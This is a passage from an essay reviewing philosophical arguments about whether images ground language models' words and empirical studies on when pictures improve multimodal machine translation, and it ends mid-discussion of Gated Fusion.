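Chalmers mentions three ways to defend language models against the charge that they can't think because they have no senses. The first is to say that text input is itself a sort of sense, and the second is to say that thinking doesn't need senses. The third is to give up on pure language models and defend only those that process images and audio or control a body. The first and third defences seem to conflict over the typed-out photograph of the bat. If text input is a sense, the model senses the bat in either format, but if only image input counts, it senses the bat in the image and not in the typed-out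 version.

Chalmers distinguishes three strands of sensing: input from the outside world, the system's representation of that input, and sensory experience. A picture and its textual equivalent are the same as input, because they carry the same information from the same camera. The system may represent them differently. An image encoder processes neighbouring pixels together in patches, whereas a text model has to recover the layout from a very long string of numbers. But this difference comes from the design of the system, and Chalmers points out that a digital sensory system need not represent things in a picture-like way. Changing the file format also gives no reason to think that the system has gained sensory experience. So if processing a picture does differ in kind from processing its textual equivalent, the difference must come from what the system does with the input.

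### Linking one representation to another

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that linking the vector for "dog" to the vectors for photographs of dogs, as vision-language models do, ties one representation to another and leaves open how either is about a dog. Resemblance to dogs wouldn't be enough to make the visual representation about them, because resemblance is too common. For example, after seeing a few colour words paired with their numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could produce roughly the right codes for other colour words, so its text-trained vectors matched the structure of colour fairly well. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't count this match alone as reference, because one can find some matching structure between almost any two sets of things.

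In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the point by imagining a device, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does over a lifetime. A model trains on many of these recordings by predicting each moment from the ones before it. It would connect the word "football" to the look of a pitch, the sound of a kick and the motion of a leg, so it would have as much sensorimotor grounding as a model could have. Yet it would still only be predicting what comes next in other people's recordings, as a language model does with text. They conclude that sensorimotor grounding, however rich, doesn't imply reference.

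They grant that the recordings hold far more information about the world than text does, and that such a model might well speak better as a result. They call this a difference of degree and place today's image-caption collections much closer to plain text than to the sensorigraph.

### An informational link and a history of selection

In the published article, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding, both from theories philosophers developed for animals. The first, which is causal-informational, is that a state inside the system, such as a pattern of activity in a network, must carry information about something in the world. The causal chain linking the two may be long and run through other people, like the one from Luke's text message back to Peano.

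Carrying information is not enough to make something a representation, however. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nobody thinks they are statements about it. They also can't be wrong, whereas a representation can. The second condition, which is meant to explain how a representation can be wrong, is that the state must have the function of carrying its information. It gets this function from a history of selection. Hearts thump as well as pump blood, but only pumping is their function, since hearts exist today because pumping kept earlier animals alive. In the same way, certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution kept them for doing so. When one fires and there is no edge, it has failed at its function and misrepresented the scene.

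Learning can also select a network's internal states, since training keeps those that reduce errors and alters the rest. It is hard to show that training ever selects a language model's states because they carry information about the world, given that the model's immediate task is to predict the next token.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the further training that chatbots receive. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with fewer falsehoods, and an algorithm then makes the preferred answers more probable. Whether an answer is true depends on the world. If a state inside the model survives this training because it carries information about where Paris is, then carrying that information is its function. The model may still get many facts wrong, but its internal states can now count as right or wrong about the world.

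The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that, on this view, whether a model's words mean anything depends on a rather marginal procedure, although models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière replied that how impressive a system is and whether its internal states have meaning are separate questions, since many simple organisms have meaningful internal states and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without any.

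Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Their best case is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers found directions in its vector space that recorded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square's recorded value, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. Keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict legal moves, so training favored it. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited domains, because ordinary conversation has nothing like Othello's fixed rules and squares.

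Their theory has an odd consequence. If an untrained model's random parameters happened to match those of a fully trained model exactly, the two would translate every sentence identically. But on their view, the untrained model's states would refer to nothing, at least until some training gave it a history.

### Why a picture is neither necessary nor sufficient

If text-only models can meet both conditions, pictures are not necessary for reference. Pictures are not sufficient either. A photograph carries information about what was in front of the camera, but that meets only the first condition. In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model with pixel input still needs the right learning history before it represents anything beyond patterns of pixels.

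Earlier versions of their paper use the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that learns by matching photographs to captions. In 2023 they concluded that CLIP fails to refer. By 2025 they were calling it doubtful that CLIP refers, because nothing in its training favours states that track the world beyond what the matching requires. Even this softer verdict seems harsh. Othello-GPT's training didn't favour anything beyond what predicting moves requires, yet they accept that it came to track the board because this helped it predict them. Tracking whether a photograph contains a dog surely helps CLIP match it with a caption about a dog. Photographs, unlike Othello, have no strict rules, so the outcome is less certain, but it is still possible.

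Other vision-language models keep a trained language model's parameters fixed and learn only to convert image vectors into a form it can take as input. By the same theory, such a system refers only to what the language model already referred to. The link between its words and pictures may also be weak. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues found in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* that vision-language models recalled only about half as many facts about a person or thing when shown a picture as when given the name.

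### Models trained to act

Giving a language model a robot body doesn't automatically connect its words to things either. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps like finding the apple and picking it up. Separate software moves the robot. If the robot drops the apple, nothing in the language model changes. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think the robot contributes nothing to what the language model's words are about.

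They reach a different conclusion when the outcomes of a system's actions shape the internal states that produce those actions. In a 2020 experiment they discuss, an agent in a simulated room looks at an unfamiliar object and receives the text "This is a dax". The objects then change places, the agent is told to pick up a dax, and it earns a reward only if it picks up the right object. They have little doubt that "dax" refers to an object here, though only to one in the simulated room.

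In the 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting cases have moved in this direction since they first wrote, and they name Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models. These vision-language-action models train on images, language, readings of the robot's position and records of its movements. At least some of their states persist through training because they help the robot choose actions that bring about a particular result in the world, so perception gives the model a standard of success that text doesn't.

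How far this applies depends on how the robot is trained. Training it to copy recorded demonstrations corrects it for departing from the recording, which is not quite the same as correcting it for dropping the apple. Learning by trial and error comes closer to the case of the dax. Either way, the robots provide little support for the idea that a translator needs photographs, because a photograph of a man with a bat doesn't change, whatever the translator writes under it.

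### Three translators

Coelho Mollo and Millière write about chatbots, games and robots, but their two conditions can also be applied to translation systems. Three simple systems that translate English into French can serve as examples.

The first system trains only on pairs of sentences. It meets the first condition because the people who wrote the English and the French knew about bats. The second condition is harder to meet. Training favours a state that distinguishes the animal from the cricket bat, since French uses a different word for each. Training may have selected that state because it carries information about animals and sports equipment, or only because it helps predict what French translators write. Othello-GPT supports the first reading, but vocabulary is much messier than a board game.

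The stronger argument, from training for factual accuracy, doesn't carry over easily either. "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" should become "La tour Eiffel est à Berlin", and a system that wrote "Paris" would have mistranslated it. A translation has to be faithful to the original sentence, whether or not that sentence is true, so rewarding good translations doesn't reward truth in the way Coelho Mollo and Millière need. (A chatbot that somebody uses to translate may still have states that earlier training selected for accuracy.) On this theory, it is unclear whether the first system's words refer.

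The second system also receives a photograph with every sentence, but its training captions never require one. The usefulness of a picture for predicting a translation can be written as

$$I(Y; V \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, V)$$

Here $X$ is the English sentence, $V$ the picture and $Y$ the French translation. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about the translation given the sentence, and $H(Y \mid X, V)$ is the average uncertainty given both the sentence and the picture. If the human translators never saw the pictures, as with Multi30K's German training captions, their choices could depend only on the text, so the difference between the two is zero. A translator who reads "He is holding a bat" and guesses "batte" will write "batte" whether the photograph shows a cricket bat or the animal.

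The photograph carries information about the bat, so the image vectors meet the first condition. But nothing selects for states that track the object shown. A state that responded to wings would not bring the system's French closer to the translator's, and in this case would make it worse. The system might use a picture when it has too little data to learn a rare word, but a system that has learned to read the sentence doesn't need one, and some real systems have turned out to ignore their images. So the photographs haven't helped determine what the second system's words refer to.

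The third system trains on ambiguous sentences translated by people who saw the accompanying photographs. Suppose half the pictures with "He is holding a bat" show the animal and half show the sports equipment. From the sentence alone, "chauve-souris" and "batte" are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. The picture removes that uncertainty, so the difference in the formula is one bit. Training will favour a state that responds to what the man is holding, because it carries that information. The state can also be wrong. If a child's bat-shaped kite triggers it and the system writes "chauve-souris", the state has failed at what training selected it to do. Both conditions therefore seem to hold.

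They hold for rather little, though. The state separates two kinds of object in photographs, and nothing in training required it to distinguish a bat from a bird. If all the animals in the pictures were in dark places, a state that responded to darkness would work equally well, and it would be hard to say whether it represented animals or poor lighting. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say the contents of such states may not match human concepts. It also doesn't follow that the word "bat" refers to the animal when the system later gets a sentence without a picture, unless the same state is also active then.

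A fourth system could train without pictures on the same sentences, each with a line of context about an umpire or a cave. For the same reason, its training would favour a state that separates the two kinds of bat. Under the theory, the clue can be visual or verbal, as long as the translation depends on it. Likewise, training makes a system track a speaker's rising pitch only if the right translation sometimes depends on whether the speaker was asking a question.

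### Selected for language, or for the world?

Cojocariu accepts that training selects but denies that it selects for the right thing. The theory behind the two conditions gained its credibility from animals such as frogs. A frog whose visual cells fire at shadows goes hungry, so the same animal that represents flies starves if it fails to catch them. A language model gets no such direct correction from the world. Human judges compare its answers with what they believe and prefer one text to another, and only that preference reaches the model. The model's connection to the world therefore comes from the judges' own contact with it.

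He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells stop firing when the fly is taken away, but nothing in a model changes when a fire goes out. He imagines settlers on Mars with a language model trained on Earth. Their words soon change meaning, and "outside" comes to mean a deadly vacuum, but the model still generates suggestions to step outside for fresh air.

The Mars story shows the model is out of date, but out-of-date beliefs are still about something. A letter from a grandmother on Earth might contain the same advice, and nobody would say her words had stopped referring. Coupling is also too strict a test for people, who can talk about Napoleon though nothing in them changes when he does. Cojocariu could answer, much as Harnad would, that such talk rests on other words learned through direct contact, but the frog example doesn't show how many such words a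 speaker needs.

His stronger example is a photograph. Light from a cat strikes the sensor of a camera, which people designed to record scenes faithfully, and the resulting image preserves the cat's shape and colours. He argues that both conditions seem to hold, yet no one would say that the photograph refers to the cat. Some people would say that it does, and the theory also requires the system to use the information, which a photograph doesn't do. But the example is still a problem for anyone who expects photographs to ground a translation system's words. If a picture of a cat doesn't refer to the cat, adding it to the input can't make the word beside it refer to the cat.

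Cojocariu agrees with his opponents that pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, but for a different reason. He thinks grounding comes from a living creature encountering things one after another, from its own place in the world and with something at stake. A child has met cats before she learns the word "cat", so the word attaches to a connection she already has. Processing photographs in large batches doesn't build such a connection, so adding a camera only supplies data. By this standard, the third translator fails as completely as the first. The child's case is persuasive about how people learn words, but it doesn't show that words can't come to refer to things in another way.

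Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects to both sides' starting assumption that reference is a single link between a word and a thing. Nobody can inspect such a link in another person. People judge that someone is talking about Paris from how she uses the name, whether she can tell the French city from the one in Texas, and whether she accepts corrections. Rhee calls the whole pattern a referential profile, which also includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, feelings and social uses. Human language carries traces of these profiles, and training turns the traces into numerical relations spread across a model. Rhee concludes that a language model may have a derivative kind of reference that depends entirely on language.

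If reference works like this, there may be no missing link for a picture of Paris to supply, and the picture would only add to a profile that text has already partly filled in. The contribution of images would then be a matter of degree, which fits the learning claim better than the reference claim. But Rhee's account also has a gap. If people can attribute reference only through performance, they would attribute it equally to the trained model and to the one that got the same parameters by luck. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that only the trained model refers. Rhee might agree, since Rhee also accepts that a word needs a historical connection to its referent, but then the profile alone isn't enough for reference.

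### Reference without understanding

Even if the third translator's states are about bats, the translator need not understand anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of neurons that detect edges, whose activity represents an edge even though the neurons don't know what an edge is. The same could be true of states inside a network. They say that having states that are about things may be necessary for understanding, knowledge or consciousness, but isn't enough for any of them.

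This also answers one reader's complaint under their post, that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it and that more elaborate causes change nothing. The complaint has some force against machine understanding, but the post doesn't claim that machines understand. A second reader's complaint is harder to dismiss. Engineers also tune the states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour, so a controller might meet both conditions too. A defender could accept this and say that a controller represents, in a very simple way, something like the temperature in a tank. On that view, reference is a modest achievement, much less than most people hope for when they say that pictures ground a system's words.

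Rhee likewise denies that derivative reference brings understanding. Chalmers notes that perception can be unconscious, so even a system that perceived the bat in a photograph might experience nothing.

Cojocariu is the exception, because he makes experience part of grounding. He holds that a system with no experience of bats can't have words that refer to them, so the question of reference can't be settled before the question of experience. On that view, a better image encoder is irrelevant until someone shows that the translator experiences anything when it receives the photograph.

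## When a picture holds information that the sentence lacks

The context claim doesn't depend on whether a system's words refer to anything. How much a picture can improve a translation depends on what it adds to the sentence. The formula from the case of the second translator, $I(Y; V \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, V)$, measures this as the fall in uncertainty about the translation. For a choice between options with probabilities $p_i$, the uncertainty in bits is

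$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the formula for the picture's contribution averages this over many sentences and pictures.

For the third translator, "He is holding a bat" was equally likely to need "batte" or "chauve-souris", and a photograph removed that one bit of uncertainty. If the photograph were slightly blurred, someone looking at it might put the chance that it shows the animal at 98 percent. The remaining uncertainty would be 0.14 bits, so the picture would have added 0.86 bits of information.

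Assuming even odds overstates how much a picture can add. If 95 in 100 such sentences are about sport, the sentence leaves only 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and pictures can't add more than that on average. A system that always writes "batte" will be right 95 times. Pictures matter a great deal for the other five sentences, but these barely affect average accuracy.

A picture does not help if the sentence already settles the translation, as with "bank" in "He sat on the bank of the river". It also does not help if the target language has one word for both senses. Li, Ataman and Sennrich (2021), in *Vision Matters When It Should*, give the example of "wall", which is "Wand" in German for a wall inside a building and "Mauer" for one outside. French has "mur" for both, so a photograph of the wall can help translate the word into German but not into French.

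The formula describes an ideal reader. A real system may gain less because it ignores or misinterprets the picture. A picture may also help where the formula gives zero, if the system has misunderstood a clear sentence.

### Sorting sentences by whether they need a picture

In *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,053 English sentences, each with a picture, by what a translator would need to put them into Chinese. Some sentences are unambiguous, such as "The speed limit is 30." Others contain an ambiguity that the text resolves, as when "bank" is followed by "of the river". The rest need the picture, as when a man has a "bat" that could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

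Language models did most of the sorting. One model listed expressions whose possible readings would need different Chinese translations. Two others labelled whether each sentence made the intended reading clear without the picture. Their labels matched for 79 percent of the sentences, and a fourth model resolved the rest. When a sentence was ambiguous, the team kept the example only if the picture fit one reading clearly better than the others. Two students then checked all 3,300 remaining candidates and removed 247.

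The team translated 344 test sentences with Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small vision-language model, once with the picture and once without. Nothing else changed between the two runs. The COMET scores were:

| Sentences | Number | Text only | With picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | 104 | 89.19 | 89.51 | +0.32 |
| Resolved by the text | 78 | 87.31 | 87.45 | +0.14 |
| Picture needed | 162 | 82.79 | 86.85 | +4.06 |
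| All | 344 | 85.75 | 87.79 | +2.04 |

Almost all of the improvement is in the group where the formula predicts it. This is good evidence for the context claim, because the team assigned the labels without looking at how well Qwen translated the sentences. But the result probably overstates how much pictures help in ordinary use, because the team kept an ambiguous sentence only if its picture resolved the ambiguity.

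A single picture can raise the score by far more than the average of about four points. Given only the text "The dummies need to be cleaned", the model translated "dummies" as the Chinese for mannequins. When it also had the photograph, it used the Chinese for babies' pacifiers, and the COMET score rose from 57.6 to 98.0. For the average gain to be so much smaller, many sentences in the group must have gained little or nothing. A model will often guess the right meaning from the text alone, so adding the picture doesn't improve the translation.

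### Why a list of ambiguous words predicts badly

Processing a picture takes time, so Wang and colleagues wanted to predict from the text alone whether a sentence needed one. A simple method is to use the picture whenever the sentence contains a word from a list of ambiguous words. This gave the right answer for 44 percent of the test sentences, fewer than the 53 percent that always answering "no picture needed" would have gotten right.

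The list flagged 69.2 percent of the sentences whose text made the meaning clear but only 48.1 percent of those that needed a picture. In "A baseball pitcher is throwing a pitch", both "pitcher" and "pitch" are ambiguous on their own, but "baseball" settles their meaning. The list flagged so many sentences unnecessarily because it could identify ambiguous words but couldn't account for the words that settle them. This doesn't explain why it missed about half of the sentences that did need a picture. Words such as "dummies" and "showers" are probably easy to leave off a list, because most people think of only one meaning until they see a photograph of the other.

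Sentence length was no better as a guide. Giving pictures to the shortest sentences produced worse translations than giving them out at random, even though short sentences offer less context. Wang and colleagues succeeded with a small language model trained to read the whole sentence. It was right for 86 percent of the test sentences and flagged 84.6 percent of those that needed a picture, compared with 11.5 percent of those that the text resolved.

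*Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* describes how the organisers of the 2017 competition built a test set of ambiguous captions. They chose captions containing any of 56 English verbs with more than one sense. One was "pass", as in "A man on a motorcycle is passing another vehicle" and "A red train is passing over the water on a bridge". The French translations have "dépasse" for the motorcycle and "traverse" for the train, while the German ones have "fährt" for both. A picture therefore can't help with the choice of German verb. It can hardly help with the French one either, because "another vehicle" and "over the water" already make the sense clear.

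Whether a sentence needs a picture therefore depends on the language pair as well as the sentence. Wang and colleagues' labels hold for translation into Chinese, but some would change for German or French.

Similar reasoning applies to software that translates text in pictures, such as the labels on a diagram. The picture helps the software find the words and put them in order. But *ImgMT* (2026), a paper on this task, notes that once the software has extracted text that makes sense by itself, the surrounding image may add little to the translation.

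### How an average hides the effect

The overall gain of 2.04 points in the table is as large as it is because 47 percent of the test sentences needed a picture. Wang and colleagues took their sentences mainly from collections that other researchers had assembled to contain ambiguities, so this share is no guide to ordinary text. If a share $s$ of sentences gains $\Delta$ points each and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is

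$$\bar{\Delta} = s \cdot \Delta$$

When one sentence in twenty needs a picture and each of those gains about 4 points, the average gain across all sentences is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points. That is less than the 0.32 points Qwen3.5-9B gained on sentences with no ambiguity to resolve. A researcher who saw only the average would reasonably attribute it to noise and wrongly conclude that pictures don't matter.

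A small average gain can also hide losses on some sentences. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older vision-language model. Pictures raised its score by 1.96 points on the sentences that needed them and lowered it by 2.93 points on the unambiguous ones. The two effects nearly cancelled, leaving an overall gain of 0.06 points.

Even Qwen3.5-9B translated some sentences worse with the picture. It scored 87.79 overall when it used every picture, but would have scored 88.93 if it had used the picture only for sentences where doing so raised the score. No real system could choose this way, because it would need the reference translations, but the difference shows that a picture can make a translation worse when the translation doesn't need it.

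### Captions translated without their pictures

Elliott and colleagues did not show the pictures to Multi30K's German translators, because they wanted to stay close to an ordinary translation task. In one example they point out, a caption describes a girl on her phone "gliding slowly down the street". The girl is on skates, but the translator, unable to see this, chose a form of "schweben", which means to float.

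Li and colleagues found that the German words for "wall" in Multi30K don't always match the photographs. In a caption about bricklayers constructing a wall, the translator used "Wand", the word for an indoor wall. Another caption for the same photograph mentions scaffolding and red brick, so the word should probably have been "Mauer", which is used for outdoor walls. A system that used the photograph and wrote "Mauer" would get a lower BLEU score because the reference has "Wand".

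Training on such translations does not teach a system to use the pictures. Li and colleagues showed this with a text-only system and two small multimodal ones. On the standard German test, the text-only system scored 40.53 BLEU and the multimodal systems scored 41.22 and 39.86. Giving the multimodal systems the wrong pictures changed their scores by no more than 0.02. The test captions could simply have been too easy, so Li and colleagues also tested the systems on captions with ambiguous verbs, where a picture ought to help. The wrong pictures still made almost no difference, which showed that the systems had not learned to use pictures even for captions that required them.

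Next they built a training set in which the pictures did matter. They started with 3.3 million English captions and removed, among others, those with nouns that reveal a person's gender. The remaining 91,601 captions contained many words like "he" and "her". They used Google Translate to translate these captions into Turkish, which uses "o" for both "he" and "she", so a system translating back into English must get the gender from the picture or guess. The text-only system chose the right gender 73.9 percent of the time. One of the multimodal systems, with the same design as before, was right 80.9 percent of the time, but 64.4 percent when it received the wrong pictures.

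Several early studies found that pictures made little difference to translation, and some researchers suspected that the systems couldn't use them. Li and colleagues showed that the training data was a large part of the problem. Their Turkish sentences are artificial, however, so the experiment shows that a simple system can learn to use a picture, but not how often a real translator would need one.

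Their explanation also fits German better than the other languages. They write that Multi30K's captions were translated without the images, but the French and Czech translators saw the images. For those two languages, a more likely reason for the small gains is that the captions seldom leave anything unclear that a picture could resolve.

### Pictures found by searching for the sentence

Photo captions are not typical of the text people translate. Long, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Necessity of Visual Modality in Multimodal Machine Translation*, also tested English–German translation on news, United Nations documents and the Bible. These texts had no pictures, so the team searched Bing using keywords from each sentence and took five images per sentence.

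The multimodal system beat the text-only one by 4.73 BLEU points on Multi30K. But the same system with blank images beat it by 4.09 points, so most of the improvement can't have come from the pictures' content. The fairer comparison is between retrieved pictures and blank ones, which differ by 0.64 points. The team also checked 1,000 sentences from each collection and counted those in which at least half of the search keywords didn't name an object or person that a picture could show.

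| Collection | Sentences per 1,000 with mostly unpicturable keywords | BLEU gain over blank images |
|---|---|---|
| Multi30K | 27 | 0.64 |
| Global Voices (news) | 94 | 0.35 |
| WMT'16 (news) | 796 | 0.10 |
| Bible | 398 | 0.03 |
| MultiUN (UN documents) | 818 | 0.01 |

Long and colleagues conclude that pictures mostly help, but help less as the vocabulary becomes harder to picture. The second claim is plausible, since it is hard to imagine a photograph that would help anyone translate a typical sentence from the UN collection, such as "Development assistance cannot by itself prevent or end conflict".

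The experiment is a poor test of the context claim, though. A search for "man holding bat" will return a photograph of some bat, but not the one the writer had in mind. If the picture depends only on the sentence, it can't add information about what the sentence means, so the gain in the formula must be zero.

A weak system might still learn something from such pictures about what its words stand for, and these systems were weak, scoring below 10 BLEU on both news collections. Filtering out pictures and parts of pictures that matched the text badly raised the score on the Bible by almost a point. This result bears more on whether pictures help a system learn what words mean than on whether they supply context that the sentence lacks. The small networks that Long and colleagues used are also very different from current vision-language models.

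### Culture-bound words

Some words name things particular to one place. A "tianguis" is a Mexican street market, and an English translator can keep the word or write "flea market". Translating "flea market" back into Mexican Spanish is harder, because the translator has to know that the market is a tianguis, which a photograph could show.

In *CAMMT*, Villa-Cueva, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2025) collected 5,817 photographs from 23 regions, each with a sentence in English and in one of 19 other languages. They tested five vision-language models with and without the photographs. They scored the translations with chrF++, which mainly compares sequences of characters. On average, the photographs raised scores for translation into English by 0.7 to 2.5 points. For translation out of English, the change was between −0.1 and +0.7 points.

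Native speakers saw a clearer difference. They made 126 comparisons, covering three of the models, 21 regional varieties and both translation directions. The versions made with photographs won 85, the text-only versions won 37, and four were ties. For translations into English, speakers preferred the photograph version 432 times because it got an ambiguous word right, and the text-only version 174 times for the same reason. For correct gender, the count was 33 to 2. The split was much closer for natural regional phrasing, at 1,329 to 1,046. This is roughly what one would expect if photographs mainly supply missing facts, since a photograph of a market shows what kind of market it is but not how people there phrase a sentence.

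Photographs helped only a little with culture-bound words. Villa-Cueva and colleagues replaced these words with generic English terms and counted how often the models restored the local word. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the models, did so 41.7 percent of the time from text alone and 44.1 percent with the photograph. The gain was probably small partly because the sentences can already supply the cultural context. A language model wrote them by turning questions and answers about the photographs into statements, such as "The name for this type of Mexican informal market is flea market". The word "Mexican" already gives a translator most of what the photograph would.

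They also ran the test with photographs from unrelated items. Gemini's average for translation into English was 68.1 with no photograph, 68.7 with the right one and 66.2 with an unrelated one. The other models followed the same pattern, so the improvement came from what the photographs showed, not from simply having an image. For Gemini and two of the other models, an unrelated photograph lowered the average more than the right one raised it, while for the remaining two the gain was larger than the loss.

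Later results on culture-bound words are less encouraging. In *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?*, Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova (2026) tested six models on 57 Russian and 44 Chinese items from the same collection, again with generic English terms in place of the local ones. Matching photographs slightly lowered the scores of five models in Russian and had mixed effects in Chinese, though with so few items, small differences could easily be chance. All six models had gained from photographs on sentences with ordinary ambiguous words. Unrelated photographs had effects too large to be chance, at least in the worst cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 17.1 points in Russian and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 27.1 in Chinese, far more than one wrong noun per sentence could account for.

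### Pictures that came with the text

Captions describe what is in a photograph, so the words and the picture largely repeat each other, but people posting on social media often leave out what their readers can see. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collected such posts in *Beyond Words Alone* to test translation from Chinese into English. In one post, the word "单反" accompanies a photograph of tennis. It normally means a single-lens reflex camera, but here it is short for a one-handed backhand.

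Their 498 posts fall into three equal groups: those that readers need only knowledge of internet slang to understand, those that need only the picture, and those that need both. A language model that the team trained to imitate human ratings scored the translations from 0 to 3. Across 17 model configurations, pictures raised the average score by 0.280 for posts that needed only the picture, by 0.197 for those that needed both, and by 0.050 for those that needed only knowledge of slang. When the team gave four of the configurations random pictures, the scores did not improve on average in any group.

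The way the team selected posts partly explains this result. They started with about 18,000 posts and used a Gemini model to translate those that passed a rough first filter, once with the picture and once without. They kept 1,045 in which the picture improved the translation by at least one point, and took most of the final test from these after further checks. It is therefore unsurprising that pictures help on the test, but they help less than this selection would suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 0.175 points on the posts that needed just a picture, although posts had to show a gain of at least one point to be selected. Some of the original gains may have been luck. Others may have disappeared when the team rewrote the posts and regenerated the pictures to protect people's privacy.

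Manuals also come with pictures, which can help in a less specific way. Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova wrote a short text for an imaginary truck maker's service manual and drew a figure to accompany it. With the figure, GPT-4o replaced a wrong French term for threadlocker, a glue that stops screws from loosening, with the standard "frein-filet". But the French scores for a different passage from the manual also rose when they attached the same figure to it. The figure may have shown only that the text was about vehicle repair, in which case the heading "workshop manual" might have helped as much. The trial used only one figure and two passages, and the Russian results were inconsistent.

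Many of the social media posts require more from a translator than understanding the picture. One begins "肥宅复健 Day 1", roughly "fat homebody's rehab, day 1". A translator can tell from the photograph whether the writer has started exercising or is recovering from an injury, but still has to find an English phrase that keeps the writer's self-deprecating joke.

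## Whether translation systems use the picture

A system given pictures can translate better than a text-only one without using what the pictures show. Long and colleagues' multimodal system, for example, kept most of its lead when its images were blank. A more direct test is to swap the right picture for an unrelated one, as Li, Ataman and Sennrich did with their Turkish sentences.

### Swapping in the wrong picture

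Elliott (2018), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, turned this test into a measure he called image awareness:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left[E(x_i, y_i, v_i) - E(x_i, y_i, \bar{v}_i)\right]$$

$D$ is the test set, $x_i$ is a source sentence, $y_i$ is its reference translation, $v_i$ is the picture paired with $x_i$, and $\bar{v}_i$ is a picture paired with a different sentence. $E$ is any score of the system's performance. The measure is positive if the system does better with the right pictures than with the wrong ones.

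Elliott tested three English–German systems on the 1,014 tuning captions in Multi30K and shuffled the pictures five times. He measured the probability each system gave to the reference translation, and its Meteor score. Like BLEU, Meteor compares a system's output with the reference, but it is better suited to single sentences. A system passed if it scored significantly better with the right pictures than with the shuffled ones.

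| System | What the picture does | Meteor, right picture | Meteor, wrong picture | Passed on Meteor | Passed on probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trgmul | Rescales the vectors of the German words | 57.3 | 57.3 | No | Yes |
| decinit | Sets the decoder's starting state | 57.0 | 56.8 | Yes | No |
| hierattn | Lets the decoder attend to regions of the image | 55.0 | 53.3 | Yes | Yes |

Elliott counts two of the three systems as sensitive to the swap in the published paper, but only one in the abstract in the conference's online record. Both numbers could come from the table, where two systems pass on each score but only hierattn passes on both.

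A system can also pass the test while barely using the pictures or while translating badly. The wrong pictures lowered decinit's score by only 0.2 points. Hierattn clearly responded to its pictures, but it was the worst translator of the three even with the right ones. One caption describes a man with Mardi Gras beads around his neck. With the wrong photograph, hierattn wrote that he had a Hawaiian shirt on his neck, and with the right one it wrote an ungrammatical sentence about a bald man. Neither translation mentions the beads, though the second scored five points higher.

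In his acknowledgements, Elliott recalls telling a colleague that there was "indisputable evidence" that images improved translation. He adds that he is no longer sure he agrees with that claim.

The measure also has a weakness, which is easier to see with a third score, for the same system without any picture:

$$s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{wrong}} = (s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{none}}) + (s_{\text{none}} - s_{\text{wrong}})$$

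The first bracket measures how much the right picture improves the translation, and the second measures how much the wrong picture worsens it. A system that gains nothing from the right picture can still pass if wrong pictures make its translations worse, so later studies usually include a text-only score.

### Hiding words from the system

Elliott suspected that the training data was part of the problem, because Multi30K's German translators had worked without the photographs. In *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) suspected that the captions were too easy. They tested this by replacing words in the English captions with blank markers, in both training and testing.

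In one version, they removed only the colour words, about 3 percent of all words. Three multimodal systems translated these captions significantly better than a text-only system, though they had shown no significant advantage on complete captions. In the 247 test captions that had lost a colour, the text-only system guessed 32.5 percent of the colours correctly, while the two systems that could attend to parts of the image got 44.5 percent right.

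Another version of the experiment removed the main nouns for things a photograph could show, about a quarter of all the words. Adding pictures then raised Meteor scores by up to 4.2 points for French, 2.7 for German and 1.7 for Czech. One caption became "a young [blank] in [blank] holding a tennis [blank]". The text-only system's translation gave a boy in blue, while the multimodal system's correctly gave a young woman in white.

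Finally, they kept only the first few words of each caption, in 16 degrees from none to 30. With no words left, the system knew only how long the caption was and had to describe the photograph in French. It still beat its text-only counterpart by about 7 points. For one of the systems, Caglayan and colleagues also tried the wrong pictures:

| Words left at the start of the caption | Text only | Right picture | Wrong picture |
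|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 25.9 |
| 6 | 39.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| 12 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
| 20 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| All | 70.6 | 70.9 | 70.2 |

The system relies on the picture a good deal when it has only four words, and hardly at all when it has the whole caption. With four words, the right picture raises the score by 3.7 points and the wrong one lowers it by 2.7. With complete captions, both effects are below half a point. The system's design is the same in every row, so these early systems could use pictures, and the complete captions were the main reason they didn't learn to.

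### Why pictures can help a system that ignores them

Many researchers had nevertheless reported gains of around one BLEU point from pictures on complete captions. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, explained how this could happen. They built Gated Fusion, whose gate works like this:

$$H = H_{\text{text}} + \Lambda v$$

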